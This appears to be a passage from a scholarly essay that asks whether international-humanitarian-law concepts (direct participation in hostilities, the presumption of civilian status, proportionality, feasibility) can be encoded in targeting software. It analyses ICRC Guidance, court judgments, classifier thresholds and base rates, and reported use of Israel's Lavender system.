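The ICRC concedes that whether a preparation counts as direct participation depends on many circumstances that nobody can fully describe in the abstract. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a diplomatic meeting in Geneva, Suchman (2016) argues that military rules generally have this limit. Nobody knows the conditions of combat in advance, so whoever writes a rule relies on the judgement of those who will carry it out. She calls this strategic vagueness and considers it useful among competent people. She concludes that nobody can translate the judgement behind distinction into executable code. The ICRC's concession supports her as far as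 hand-written rules go. Whether a classifier trained on examples meets the same obstacle is a separate question. She addresses it only in a footnote, arguing that learning programs still depend on data in a specified format.

### Five hard cases

A lookout in an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities, even if he is one of several and the ambush would have succeeded without him. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly peeped into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. Whether she took a direct part depended on how important her information was to the attack. A neighbour who sees the same troops and rings her sister to warn her to stay indoors differs from a lookout in whom she calls and why, but the two may look the same on camera.

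Whether the driver of an ammunition truck is participating directly depends on where he is taking the ammunition. Taking shells to a gun in action is the clear case already mentioned, but for the ICRC taking them from a factory to a port is not direct participation. Israel's Supreme Court drew a similar line, counting a driver as a direct participant if he takes ammunition to where fighters will use it. Trips to a depot some way behind the front are borderline. The truck is a military objective in every case, so an attacker may be allowed to hit it whatever the driver's status. If he keeps his protection, though, his probable death counts as civilian harm in the proportionality calculation, so an error in participating(x, t) would make that calculation wrong too.

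The bomb assembler divides lawyers more sharply. The ICRC counts planting and detonating a roadside bomb as direct participation, but not assembling and storing one in a workshop, even though an unbroken chain of events leads from the workshop to the explosion. Its experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory are protected but disagreed about people who build improvised bombs for an armed group. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of the law of war, thinks the bomb-maker does take a direct part. The ICRC's rule on preparation narrows this disagreement, because it counts preparing a weapon for a specific attack as direct participation. Under that rule, a man building a bomb to attack tomorrow's convoy may be a lawful target, while someone at the same bench building one for storage is not. A sensor trained on the bench would not reveal the difference, though an intercepted message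 about the convoy might.

Voluntary human shields are civilians who deliberately place themselves in front of a target. The ICRC distinguishes those who physically obstruct an attack from those who are only a legal obstacle to it. Its experts discussed a woman who physically obstructed the enemy because her billowing robe hid two fighters while they shot from behind her. People who stand on a bridge to deter an air strike can't stop a bomb, but as Just Security explains, they make the attack harder to justify legally because more civilians would die in it. The ICRC infers that such people keep their protection, since they could not be a legal obstacle without it. This assumes that they are a legal obstacle, which Schmitt would deny because he counts voluntary shields as participants. The Israeli court also counts them as participants if they act freely and out of support for the armed group.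 Schmitt and the court both protect people whom fighters force to act as shields, so a program that followed either view would have to distinguish them from volunteers.

The last case is the farmer who fights at night. If he has no continuous combat function in an armed group, the ICRC holds that he loses his protection from attack when he sets out, regains it when he has hidden his rifle and returned to his farm, and loses it again the next time he sets out to fight. Lawyers call this the revolving door. The ICRC defends it as a deliberate part of the law, arguing that even a record of repeated attacks does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Between attacks, soldiers may arrest him and may use force under the rules of policing and self-defence.

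### The critics, and Melzer's reply

In 2010 a New York University law journal published four critiques of the Guidance, written by Schmitt, Kenneth Watkin, Bill Boothby and W. Hays Parks, all with backgrounds in military law, together with Melzer's reply.

Schmitt accepted the three tests in outline but thought them too narrow. The harm test counts damage to the enemy but ignores help to one's own side, which may matter as much in battle. He would also replace "and" with "or" in the nexus test, so that it covers an act that harms one party without supporting another. In code, this changes only one operator, but the test would then cover a militia that fights the government on nobody else's behalf. The ICRC holds that such violence is a matter for the police unless it is serious enough to be a separate armed conflict. As Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) note in *Direct Causation in International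 Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt also considers "one causal step" underspecified even for traditional cases, and would include acts that are operationally essential to an attack by others. Melzer answered that a looser test would erase the distinction between fighting and the general war effort, to which much of a population contributes.

Boothby concentrated on time and Watkin on membership of armed groups. Both saw an imbalance in that an army may bomb enemy soldiers in their beds but, on the ICRC's reading, may not attack a civilian who mined the road last night and will probably do so again tomorrow. Watkin wanted the law to treat an armed group's supply staff as it treats an army's. Melzer replied that if repeated attacks removed protection for good, the words "for such time as" in the text would have no effect on the people to whom they matter most. On this point his reading seems better,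 though it doesn't make the soldiers' position any easier.

Parks attacked the Guidance's ninth section in a paper subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". That section limits the force that an attacker may use, even against a lawful target, to what is actually necessary in the circumstances. Parks thought it imported police standards into war. Schmitt (2010) argues similarly in *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* that states have already balanced necessity against humanity in each rule, so neither principle is a further rule. Melzer replied that the section creates no general duty to capture rather than kill and does not require soldiers to run additional risks. The disagreement is smaller than Parks's subtitle suggests, since an ICRC footnote records that no expert claimed a right to kill where there was manifestly no military need.

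A state could encode a rule on direct participation without settling these disputes. Most of the critics want to make more people lawful targets, and an attack that satisfies the ICRC's tests will nearly always satisfy theirs. The state could therefore encode the ICRC's narrower reading, though it would give up some military advantage because its weapon would hold fire against some people whom Schmitt thinks it may attack. The italicised words would still need judgement under either reading.

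### The Israeli judgment of 2006

Israel's Supreme Court faced the same questions three years before the Guidance, when human rights groups asked it to forbid the army's policy of targeted killings. Its judgment, which also declined to recognise a third category of person, neither banned the policy nor approved it in general. Aharon Barak, who wrote the leading opinion, found no agreed standard for "for such time" and described two ends of a range.

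A civilian who takes part once or sporadically and then detaches himself regains his protection. Someone who has made a militant organisation his home and carries out a series of attacks with short rests between them does not regain it during each rest, because Barak regards the rests as preparation for the next attack. Cases between these two extremes have to be decided individually.

The court added that the army needs well-founded information about the person and carries a heavy burden of proof. It must arrest him instead of killing him if it can do so without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders. An independent investigation must follow each attack, and the harm to bystanders must be proportionate.

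Software could represent the two ends of Barak's range if it had records of a person's past acts and associations. For the cases in between, he listed factors but did not say how to weigh them. The safeguards pose a separate difficulty, because someone must establish before a missile is launched that arrest is not feasible. The court protects the night-fighting farmer less than the Guidance does between attacks, if he has joined a group, but more when the army could seize him.

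### Purpose as well as movement

The ICRC gives the example of two crowds that block a road and delay an army. One consists of refugees who do not intend to help either side. The other is delaying government troops so that insurgents can escape. The crowds could look identical from above, and the first two tests may produce the same result for both. Only the nexus test distinguishes them, because it depends on the purpose of the blockade.

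Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, and Paul Bello, a computer scientist, addressed this kind of problem in a 2012 book chapter about moving military robots into places where civilians live. They argued that a machine that cannot assume everyone present is a combatant has to work out who is one, and that this frequently requires it to attribute intentions. Human Rights Watch quotes them in *Losing Humanity* and gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier because her two children are playing near him with toy guns. A machine that registered only the movements would detect a person charging and two armed people.

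One could object that the law deliberately avoids states of mind. The ICRC separates an act's belligerent nexus from the person's subjective intent, and its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably establish motives during an operation. A civilian whom fighters force to serve as a lookout may still lose his protection. The nexus depends on whether an observer, judging from verifiable facts, could reasonably perceive the act as designed to help one party by harming another.

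The objection helps a programmer only a little. A program may ignore why the lookout agreed to serve, but it still has to recognise that he is watching the road for the ambush party, which means attributing an aim to his actions. In extreme cases, the ICRC also considers what a person knows. A driver who does not know that his van contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection, although his van moves just as it would if he knew. Briggs similarly concludes in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that, even in a very simple setting with no enemy, a robot must correctly infer the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with to obey ethical rules.

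Guarini and Bello also connect this ability with emotion, arguing that a system without emotions could not predict people's feelings and actions from its own. That is true, but people can also predict how others will act in states they have never experienced themselves. A doctor can anticipate how a patient in withdrawal will behave without ever having been addicted. The argument therefore shows that a machine would need to infer purposes, but not how it might do so. It concerns evidence and inference, so it would apply even if "direct participation" were precisely defined.

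### An attack that runs after the attacker has left

Civilians already take part in cyber operations on a large scale. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer force that receives its targets through the messaging service Telegram, had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of its founding in February 2022. In June 2026 Saito and colleagues described a case that the drafters of the tests do not seem to have foreseen. They imagine three such volunteers and assume that all three meet the harm and nexus tests.

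The first volunteer uses a language model to help write an attack script and launches it himself. The second uses a program that proposes each step of a break-in, and he approves every step before it runs. Both take a direct part, because a human decision immediately precedes the harm. The third tells a system of cooperating AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then starts it and leaves it to run. Over hours or days, the system surveys the network, writes its own attack code, adapts to the defences and causes a disruption. The article reports no documented use of such a system by volunteers in that war, but notes that the technical barrier is low.

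On the authors' reading, the third volunteer's act fails both branches of the causation test. Many steps separate it from the harm. It is also not an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation, because he has no human teammates and nobody had determined, when he acted, which machines the system would attack or how. By default his act counts as indirect participation, alongside weapons research and fund-raising, although he deliberately launched an attack on a military target. The words "for such time as" then do not apply, because there is no act of direct participation.

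Saito and colleagues reject the obvious comparison between the third volunteer and someone who lays a mine and goes home, because the person who lays a mine fixes in advance the condition on which it will explode, whereas the agents make their own decisions after the launch. They propose to measure this difference on a five-level scale of how much the human specified. At level 1 he names the target, the method and every step, and at level 5 he gives only a goal and the system chooses the rest. They place the third volunteer at level 5, though he named the organisation to attack, which sounds more like their level 4.

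Part of this argument is open to doubt. The ICRC counts people who load bombs for an attack as participants even if the target is still to be chosen, so it cannot require every detail to be settled when a person contributes. The stronger point is that the ICRC wrote the "integral part" test for groups, and this operation involves only one person.

The phrase "one causal step" has open texture in Waismann's sense. It worked well enough for rifles, mines and drone crews, but those uses do not settle whether it covers a machine that plans its own attack. If we extend the mine comparison, the volunteer takes a direct part while he configures and launches the system, and an enemy may attack him only then. If we reject the comparison, he never takes a direct part. Neither a lawyer nor a program could determine which answer is right from a complete log of what he typed and what the agents did.

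## Doubt about a person's status, and classifiers that answer in probabilities

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A war crimes judgment in the collection of the Case Matrix Network restates this presumption almost word for word. It looks like good news for a programmer. The armed guard on the food lorry and the farmer who plants a bomb every few months are hard to classify, but a program could apply the presumption to both and hold its fire:

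> treat x as a civilian if there is doubt about civilian(x)

The programmer now has to encode "doubt" instead. Soldiers are rarely certain of a stranger's status in a war zone, and if the slightest doubt ruled out an attack, they could almost never fire at anyone out of uniform. The Lieber Institute's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* accepts that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, and holds that any other view would contradict long-standing state practice. Governments, courts and the ICRC describe the permissible amount of doubt differently.

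### How much doubt protects a person

Under the ICRC's 2009 Interpretive Guidance, an attacker needs as much certainty about a person's status as he can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, but not the certainty a criminal court needs to convict. How much he can reasonably achieve depends on the intelligence he has, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to his own forces or to protected people.

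The United Kingdom set a looser standard when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. It declared that the presumption applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available to him, and that the presumption does not override his duty to protect his troops.

The United States changed its position on the presumption of civilian status in 2023. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* had denied that customary law contains such a presumption, as the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* recounts. The Department of Defense had worried that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians, partly because fighters might exploit it by hiding among them. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that a person is protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that the person is a military objective. The Lieber Institute's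 *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* points out that the manual also contains a footnote warning against misunderstanding the presumption. When it announced the revision, the department stressed that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

The Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* asks whether the new wording adds anything to the older instruction to act in good faith on the available information. The new wording does add a starting point. According to the Lieber Institute's *What’s In a Presumption?*, the manual illustrates the rule with a person about whom no incriminating information exists. In that case the rule works like the safe form of negation as failure, because the person counts as protected until somebody finds evidence against him. But the word "indicates" does not fix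 how strong that evidence must be, so even a neighbour's rumour could qualify.

The fourth standard comes from the criminal trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him of attacks on civilians. The judges held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with his information, that the person is a combatant. They listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors that may help to decide. According to the ICTY's summary of the test, a conviction in a doubtful case requires the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Remaining doubt at trial therefore benefits the accused, and a soldier might violate the presumption of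 civilian status even though prosecutors cannot prove a crime.

None of the four standards contains a number, and competent lawyers could disagree under any of them about a man digging beside a road at night who is probably planting a bomb but may be repairing a water pipe. Under the ICRC's standard, the answer depends partly on how soon a convoy will pass. A British commander would have to decide whether his remaining doubt is substantial, an American commander whether digging at night indicates hostility, and a judge in The Hague whether a reasonable person could have taken the man for a fighter.

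### When software needs a number

A commander doesn't need a numerical threshold for doubt because he has no measured probability to compare with it. He relies on evidence such as a drone picture, an informer's story and his own experience. A classifier typically produces a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the program labels a person a fighter.

Suppose that 1,000 people live in a town and 50 of them are fighters. An invented classifier flags 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians. It flags 45 fighters and, since there are 950 civilians, 95 civilians:

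> chance that a flagged person is a fighter = 45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this classifier as 90% accurate, because it is right about nine fighters in ten and nine civilians in ten. Yet about two thirds of the people it flags in the town are civilians. Civilians there outnumber fighters by nineteen to one, so the tenth of civilians it misidentifies is a larger group than the fighters it correctly flags. The result depends on the proportion of fighters in the population, which statisticians call the base rate. In a garrison with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, the same classifier would flag 810 fighters and 10 civilians, so 99% of the people flagged would be fighters. A weapons reviewer who tested it only on the garrison would greatly overestimate how often the people it flags in the town are fighters.

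A higher threshold reduces the number of wrongly flagged civilians but misses more fighters. If the classifier scores people from 1 to 100, its results in the town might look like this:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 70 | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 2 | 91% | 30 |

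An engineer can measure these rows but has no technical reason to prefer one. The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that a person is a fighter, C the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, and F the harm of leaving a fighter alive. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C, and holding fire has an expected harm of p × F. Firing therefore does less expected harm only if:

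> p > C / (C + F)

If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the person is a fighter is above 90%. If the two are equally bad, it should fire above 50%. A threshold of 32% implies that a civilian's death is less than half as bad as a fighter's escape. Whoever sets the threshold commits the army to such a ratio, even if he hasn't thought about it. The ICRC's standard also mentions the harm from mistakes in both directions, so setting the threshold is a judgement within the law of targeting, and an engineer should not make it alone while tuning a program for good test results.

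The formula also requires a real probability. A score of 70 means a 70% chance that the person is a fighter only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 70 of every 100 people with that score are fighters. A classifier calibrated in the garrison will be badly calibrated in the town.

A correct probability may still be the wrong kind of evidence. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, and civil courts generally decide by what is more likely than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks a court should make a spectator pay on this figure alone, since it is the same for all 1,000. Similarly, if 95 of the 100 people in a camp are fighters, each person has a 95% chance of being one before anybody has looked at him. An attack on the whole camp might be lawful, with the other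 five counted as expected civilian harm. But if a weapon selects people one by one, the 95% figure is no reason to select one man over another, since it is the same for a fighter and a cleaner.

Under the rule of precautions, an attacker can also check again. If a second check in the town had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 flagged fighters and about 10 of the 95 flagged civilians. The chance that a flagged person was a fighter would rise from 32% after one check to 81% after both. A second program that used the same phone records would add much less, because it would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

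### Learning without a written definition

The classifier in the example also bears on premise 1 of Sharkey's argument, that a computer carries out only procedures that someone has specified in full. Nobody has to define "fighter" to build such a program. Programmers give it many examples labelled "fighter" or "civilian", and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers match the labels as often as possible. Spam filters work this way, and language models learn from text by a related method.

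Premise 1 is still literally true, because programmers specify the training procedure and the finished classifier is an exact calculation. But premise 2, that the computer needs a specified definition of "civilian", no longer follows, because the calculation can sort people into categories that nobody has defined in words. Sharkey's comparison with a knitting pattern fits the Harpy's database of radar signals, but not a program whose programmer could not state the pattern.

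Sharkey's version of the definitional argument therefore does not hold for learned classifiers. A weaker version still holds, because people decide what counts as a fighter when they label the examples, choose the features and set the threshold.

Melzer's test and the American one classify a rebel unit's full-time cook differently. The finished program would reproduce whichever answer the people labelling its training data chose, although cooks appear nowhere in its code. If one lawyer labelled half the cooks and a colleague who disagreed labelled the rest, the program might give every cook a score near 50. An officer would probably read that score as uncertainty about the facts, when it actually came from a disagreement about the law.

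The program can separate people only by the features its operators measure. Phone records may show whom a man calls but not whether he called to pass on an order or to ask about his mother. Error rates can also differ between groups if a feature is more common in one of them.

### Men of military age

People used crude features of this kind before computers learned them. In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who his targets are but fires because their behaviour matches a pattern, or signature, that he associates with militants. The United States used such strikes in its drone campaign in Pakistan from about 2008 and later in Yemen.

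One reported feature was being a "military-age male". In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* wrote that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The White House said in May 2013 that it did not regard every such man near a target as a combatant. Becker and Shane were describing how officials counted the dead, which is different from how they chose targets. The two are connected, though, because an agency that records nearly every dead man as a combatant will find few mistakes to learn from. Written as a rule, the method was roughly this:

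> combatant(x) if male(x) and military_age(x) and in_strike_zone(x) and not proved_civilian(x)

This is the dangerous form of negation as failure, in which the absence of evidence counts against the person. It reverses the presumption in Article 50. The proxy is also a weak classifier. If all 50 fighters and 240 of the 950 civilians in the invented town are men of military age, it flags 290 people, of whom only 50, or about 17%, are fighters.

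Under the Galić judgment, an attacker may consider a person's age and sex along with other factors. In a 2013 article, Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, assessed whether each of the reported signatures could justify an attack. He concluded that transporting weapons could, but that being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity could not.

### Lavender

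The Israeli system Lavender reportedly used many more features. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked some 37,000 people as potential targets. The Israeli military disputes much of this account.

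According to the officers, in previous wars the army had approved only senior commanders for attack in their homes, after a long review of each case. In October 2023 it extended this approval to every member of Hamas's military wing, which had far too many members for such a review. One officer said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

The training labels were one weak point. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. The law normally counts them as civilians too. He thought a program that learned from a rescue worker's pattern of calls would also flag other civilians with similar patterns.

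A further difficulty follows from the way Lavender reportedly learned. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The program receives a few confirmed militants as examples, and everyone else goes in without a label. An army might well choose this method, since membership of an armed group is easier to prove than to rule out. But a program trained in this way learns how likely a person is to be on the list of known militants, which is not the chance that he is a militant. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how the two are related:

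> chance of being on the list = c × chance of being a militant

Here c is the share of all militants who are on the list. Converting a score into a probability therefore requires an estimate of how many militants there are. The equation also assumes that the list is a random sample of them. If Israel knew mainly about senior operatives, the list was not a random sample, and a high rating meant that a person resembled the militants Israel already knew about. It is not publicly known how the army's engineers dealt with this problem.

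In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book on target machines under a pen name. It gives examples of possible features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book does not name Lavender, so it is uncertain whether the program used them. All three are proxies, and the second and third lose most of their value once bombing begins, because civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

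Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that face recognition can establish who a person is, but not whether he is a civilian or has been wounded and can no longer fight. An army may therefore match a face correctly and still get the person's legal status wrong.

The threshold changed during the war, according to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. He said that on days without enough targets above the usual rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the bar was low, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. treats the threshold as the definition of an operative, and in practice it was, so lowering it in effect redefined the term without anyone amending a legal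 text.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. This 90% is the share of flagged people whom the checkers judged to be affiliated with Hamas, which is a different measure from the 90% in the invented example. The invented classifier scored only 32% on it. If Lavender's figure held for all 37,000, the program marked about 3,700 people wrongly. That is about one in 600 Gaza residents, so even a very low rate of false alarms can produce thousands of mistakes in a population of 2.3 million.

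There are reasons to think the true share of mistakes was higher. The checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed its police, and a clerk affiliated with it is a civilian. If the checkers understood "operative" as loosely as the people who labelled the training data, they would have counted some of the program's errors as successes. They also drew their sample under the threshold then in force, and lowering it later would have brought in more doubtful cases.

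After the approval, the officers said, nobody had to examine the intelligence behind a junior target. B. spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. This check removes women the program flagged by mistake, but it does not remove civilian men. If half of the 95 flagged civilians in the invented town were women and the check removed all of them, about 47 civilian men would remain on the list alongside 45 fighters. B. said the most common error occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check could not catch that error either, and some of the people marked were minors.

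### The army's answer, and later accounts

In 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 Magazine that they do not use artificial intelligence to incriminate people, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a longer public statement, updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) described Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under the IDF's written procedure, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike. A person is a lawful target under the procedure only if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities.

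That wording is close to the legal tests in the earlier sections. But the statement mostly describes what the army requires of its staff, whereas the six officers describe what they did. The statement doesn't give an error rate or say how long an analyst spends on a target. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that the tools were designed to help analysts, and that in the rush after 7 October officers began to approve the tools' suggestions almost automatically. He also warns that a model built on attributes such as "fighting aged", "male" and "connected to somebody in Hamas" would reveal little about whether a person may be attacked.

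Elliott supports his view with the army's figures. The air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. He finds careful review at that pace implausible. By his numbers, each lawyer would still have had almost 17 minutes per target, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. The strike figures also include buildings, not only people, and cover the period before the reported approval of Lavender's lists.

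A former military lawyer named Cox replied to Elliott that no rule requires a lawyer to review every target, and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with great caution. His caution is fair, because the six officers disagree on some points. One says the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another says the army added everyone Lavender marked to its tracking systems some weeks into the war. On the main points, however, several corroborate one another, and some speak against their own interest. B. defends the system and says he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

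More witnesses have since come forward in *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened in Venice in September 2026. It presents 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence insiders. According to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), they describe AI-based systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the army then bombed at home at night, knowing their families would die too. The film's title is a Hebrew military acronym for the civilians whom planners expect an attack to kill. The film builds on the earlier investigations, and Abraham wrote the Lavender report, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Abraham said the film was about policy and protocol, not mistakes.

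Policy also explains the threshold better than malfunction does. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law who wrote a 2026 paper on Lavender with Rehak, explains in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that everyone in Gaza received a score, so the army could produce targets simply by choosing a number. No government or court has said how much certainty, as a figure, the presumption of civilian status requires, so whether 90% is enough is open to argument. Lowering the threshold because the day's list is too short is much harder to defend, since the British, American and Galić standards all depend on the information about the person, and a shortage of targets adds nothing to that information. The ICRC also allows for urgency, but urgency is hard to claim here because the officers were describing men asleep at home.

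In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972 Magazine), Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, and that once an army produces targets by the thousand, reviewing each attack shows almost nothing about the overall result. He is right that a lawyer who reviews a single file cannot see how many of the other files are wrong. But a threshold is one decision that applies to thousands of files. Before approving it, a commander can ask for a table like the one for the invented town and see roughly how many civilians the threshold will put on the list.

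## Common sense and the reasonable commander

A table of error rates can show a commander how many civilians a threshold will put on the list, but he still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. In Sharkey's argument, soldiers make such decisions with common sense. Premise 3 includes the claim that the Geneva Convention of 1949 calls for common sense, and premise 4 is that machines lack it. The two premises jointly support a conclusion only if "common sense" means the same thing in both.

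### Where the phrase comes from

The words "common sense" do not appear in the Fourth Geneva Convention, the other three Conventions of 1949, or Additional Protocol I. Sharkey wrote in 2012 that the 1949 Convention "requires the use of common sense", but his only reference for the sentence was Article 50(1) of the Protocol. That article supports the other half of his sentence, on the negative definition of a civilian, but has no bearing on the 1949 text. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, he and Suchman cited the same article and put "common sense" in quotation marks, which made it look like treaty language. Suchman repeated the sentence in her 2016 paper for diplomats, again citing only that article.

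The phrase does appear in ICRC commentaries, which explain the treaties but do not bind states. The First Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers without defining either word. In its 1952 commentary, the ICRC approved of this omission, arguing that any definition would be restrictive and invite abuse, and called the meaning of the words "a matter of common sense and good faith". This is the closest match to what Sharkey wrote because it concerns a 1949 Convention and an undefined group whom soldiers may not attack, although that group is the wounded rather than civilians.

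The ICRC used almost the same words in its 1987 commentary on Article 57 of the Protocol, which contains the rule of precautions. It applied them to the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target (paragraph 2198) and to proportionality (paragraph 2208). In the second passage, the ICRC admits that the system rests partly on subjective evaluation and calls interpreting it "a question of common sense and good faith for military commanders".

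Premise 3 is therefore wrong about both the source of the phrase and the rule it applies to. The corrected premise would be that, according to the ICRC, commanders need common sense to judge how much civilian harm is too much and how hard they must look before they fire. This supports Sharkey less on the definition of "civilian" and more on proportionality, where he also thought machines would fail.

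### Good faith and everyday knowledge

The commentaries pair common sense with good faith. The ICRC wants a commander to read the rule honestly and reasonably, without exploiting its loose wording to reach the result he prefers. In computer science, by contrast, the term refers to everyday reasoning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in "Programs with Common Sense" (1959) that he wanted programs to draw obvious conclusions from everyday facts, for example to work out how a man at his desk can get to the airport when his car is at home.

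With both meanings written out, the step from premises 3 and 4 to the conclusion looks like this:

> The law requires common sense, meaning good faith and reasonable judgement. Computers have no common sense, meaning everyday knowledge, so they cannot do what the law requires.

The conclusion does not follow, because the argument uses "common sense" in both an everyday and a legal sense. The legal kind requires everyday knowledge, since good faith is little help to an officer who does not realise that a school is full on a weekday morning. But that knowledge is not sufficient, because an officer who knows village life well can still twist the rule to approve a strike. Software has no intentions of its own, so good faith has to come from the people who write, configure and deploy it.

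### "Excessive" and "feasible"

Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, but the treaty gives no unit for measuring either. Crimes of War, an educational project on the laws of war, notes that only a "concrete and direct" advantage counts. In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC interprets these words as substantial and relatively close, which rules out vague hopes of shortening the war. The commentary does not specify how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge could justify.

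Some of the logic of "excessive" can still be written down. Let h be the expected civilian harm and m the anticipated military advantage. Nearly everyone would accept this:

> if excessive(h, m), then excessive(h′, m′) whenever h′ ≥ h and m′ ≤ m

If killing ten civilians to destroy a radio mast is excessive, so is killing twelve to destroy the same mast. A program could use this rule to search an army's past decisions for contradictions and to extend agreed verdicts to new cases. If all the lawyers accept one expected death for an enemy headquarters and reject 200 for a single lorry, the rule covers every attack that is clearly better than the first or clearly worse than the second. It does not settle the many cases in between, and it cannot compare five deaths for a bridge with eight for an ammunition depot until somebody has decided how much more the depot matters.

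The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court limits punishment to attacks whose civilian harm the attacker knew would be "clearly excessive". Judges therefore do not have to decide many of the close cases, but an attack that does not meet that standard can still violate the Protocol.

"Feasible" depends on more facts. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understands "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A second look at a suspected bomb-planter is practicable for a drone with forty minutes of fuel left and no one shooting at it, but may not be for an infantry patrol under fire. A computer can store the fuel level, the position of other aircraft and the arrival time of a convoy, but someone still has to decide how long a delay the army must accept for a better look,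 and how large a risk that the man escapes.

Better equipment also raises the standard. An unmanned aircraft has no crew to protect, so its operators can often wait where a pilot could not. An army that programmed a fixed number of checks in 2015 might be doing less than is feasible with the sensors of 2026, although the wording of the treaty has not changed.

### The reasonably well-informed person

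Judges have assessed what is "excessive" from the standpoint of a reasonable person. In the Galić case, they asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. On 1 June 1993, two shells hit a football tournament in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja. About 200 people were watching, including many children and a significant number of soldiers. The judges needed no formula to decide the case because even an attack aimed at the soldiers would clearly have caused excessive harm to civilians.

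The test depends on what the commander had reason to expect at the time of the attack, not on the outcome. A commander who had good reason to expect no civilians in a warehouse does not violate the rule merely because a family was hiding there, and one who expected a massacre is not excused because the shell failed to explode.

In 2000, a committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia proposed a similar figure, the "reasonable military commander". The committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way. It added that commanders with different training and national histories might also disagree in close cases. In those cases, the standard allows a range of answers.

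In the form of a rule, the Galić test is:

> disproportionate(a) if a reasonable person with the attacker's information could expect attack a to cause excessive civilian harm

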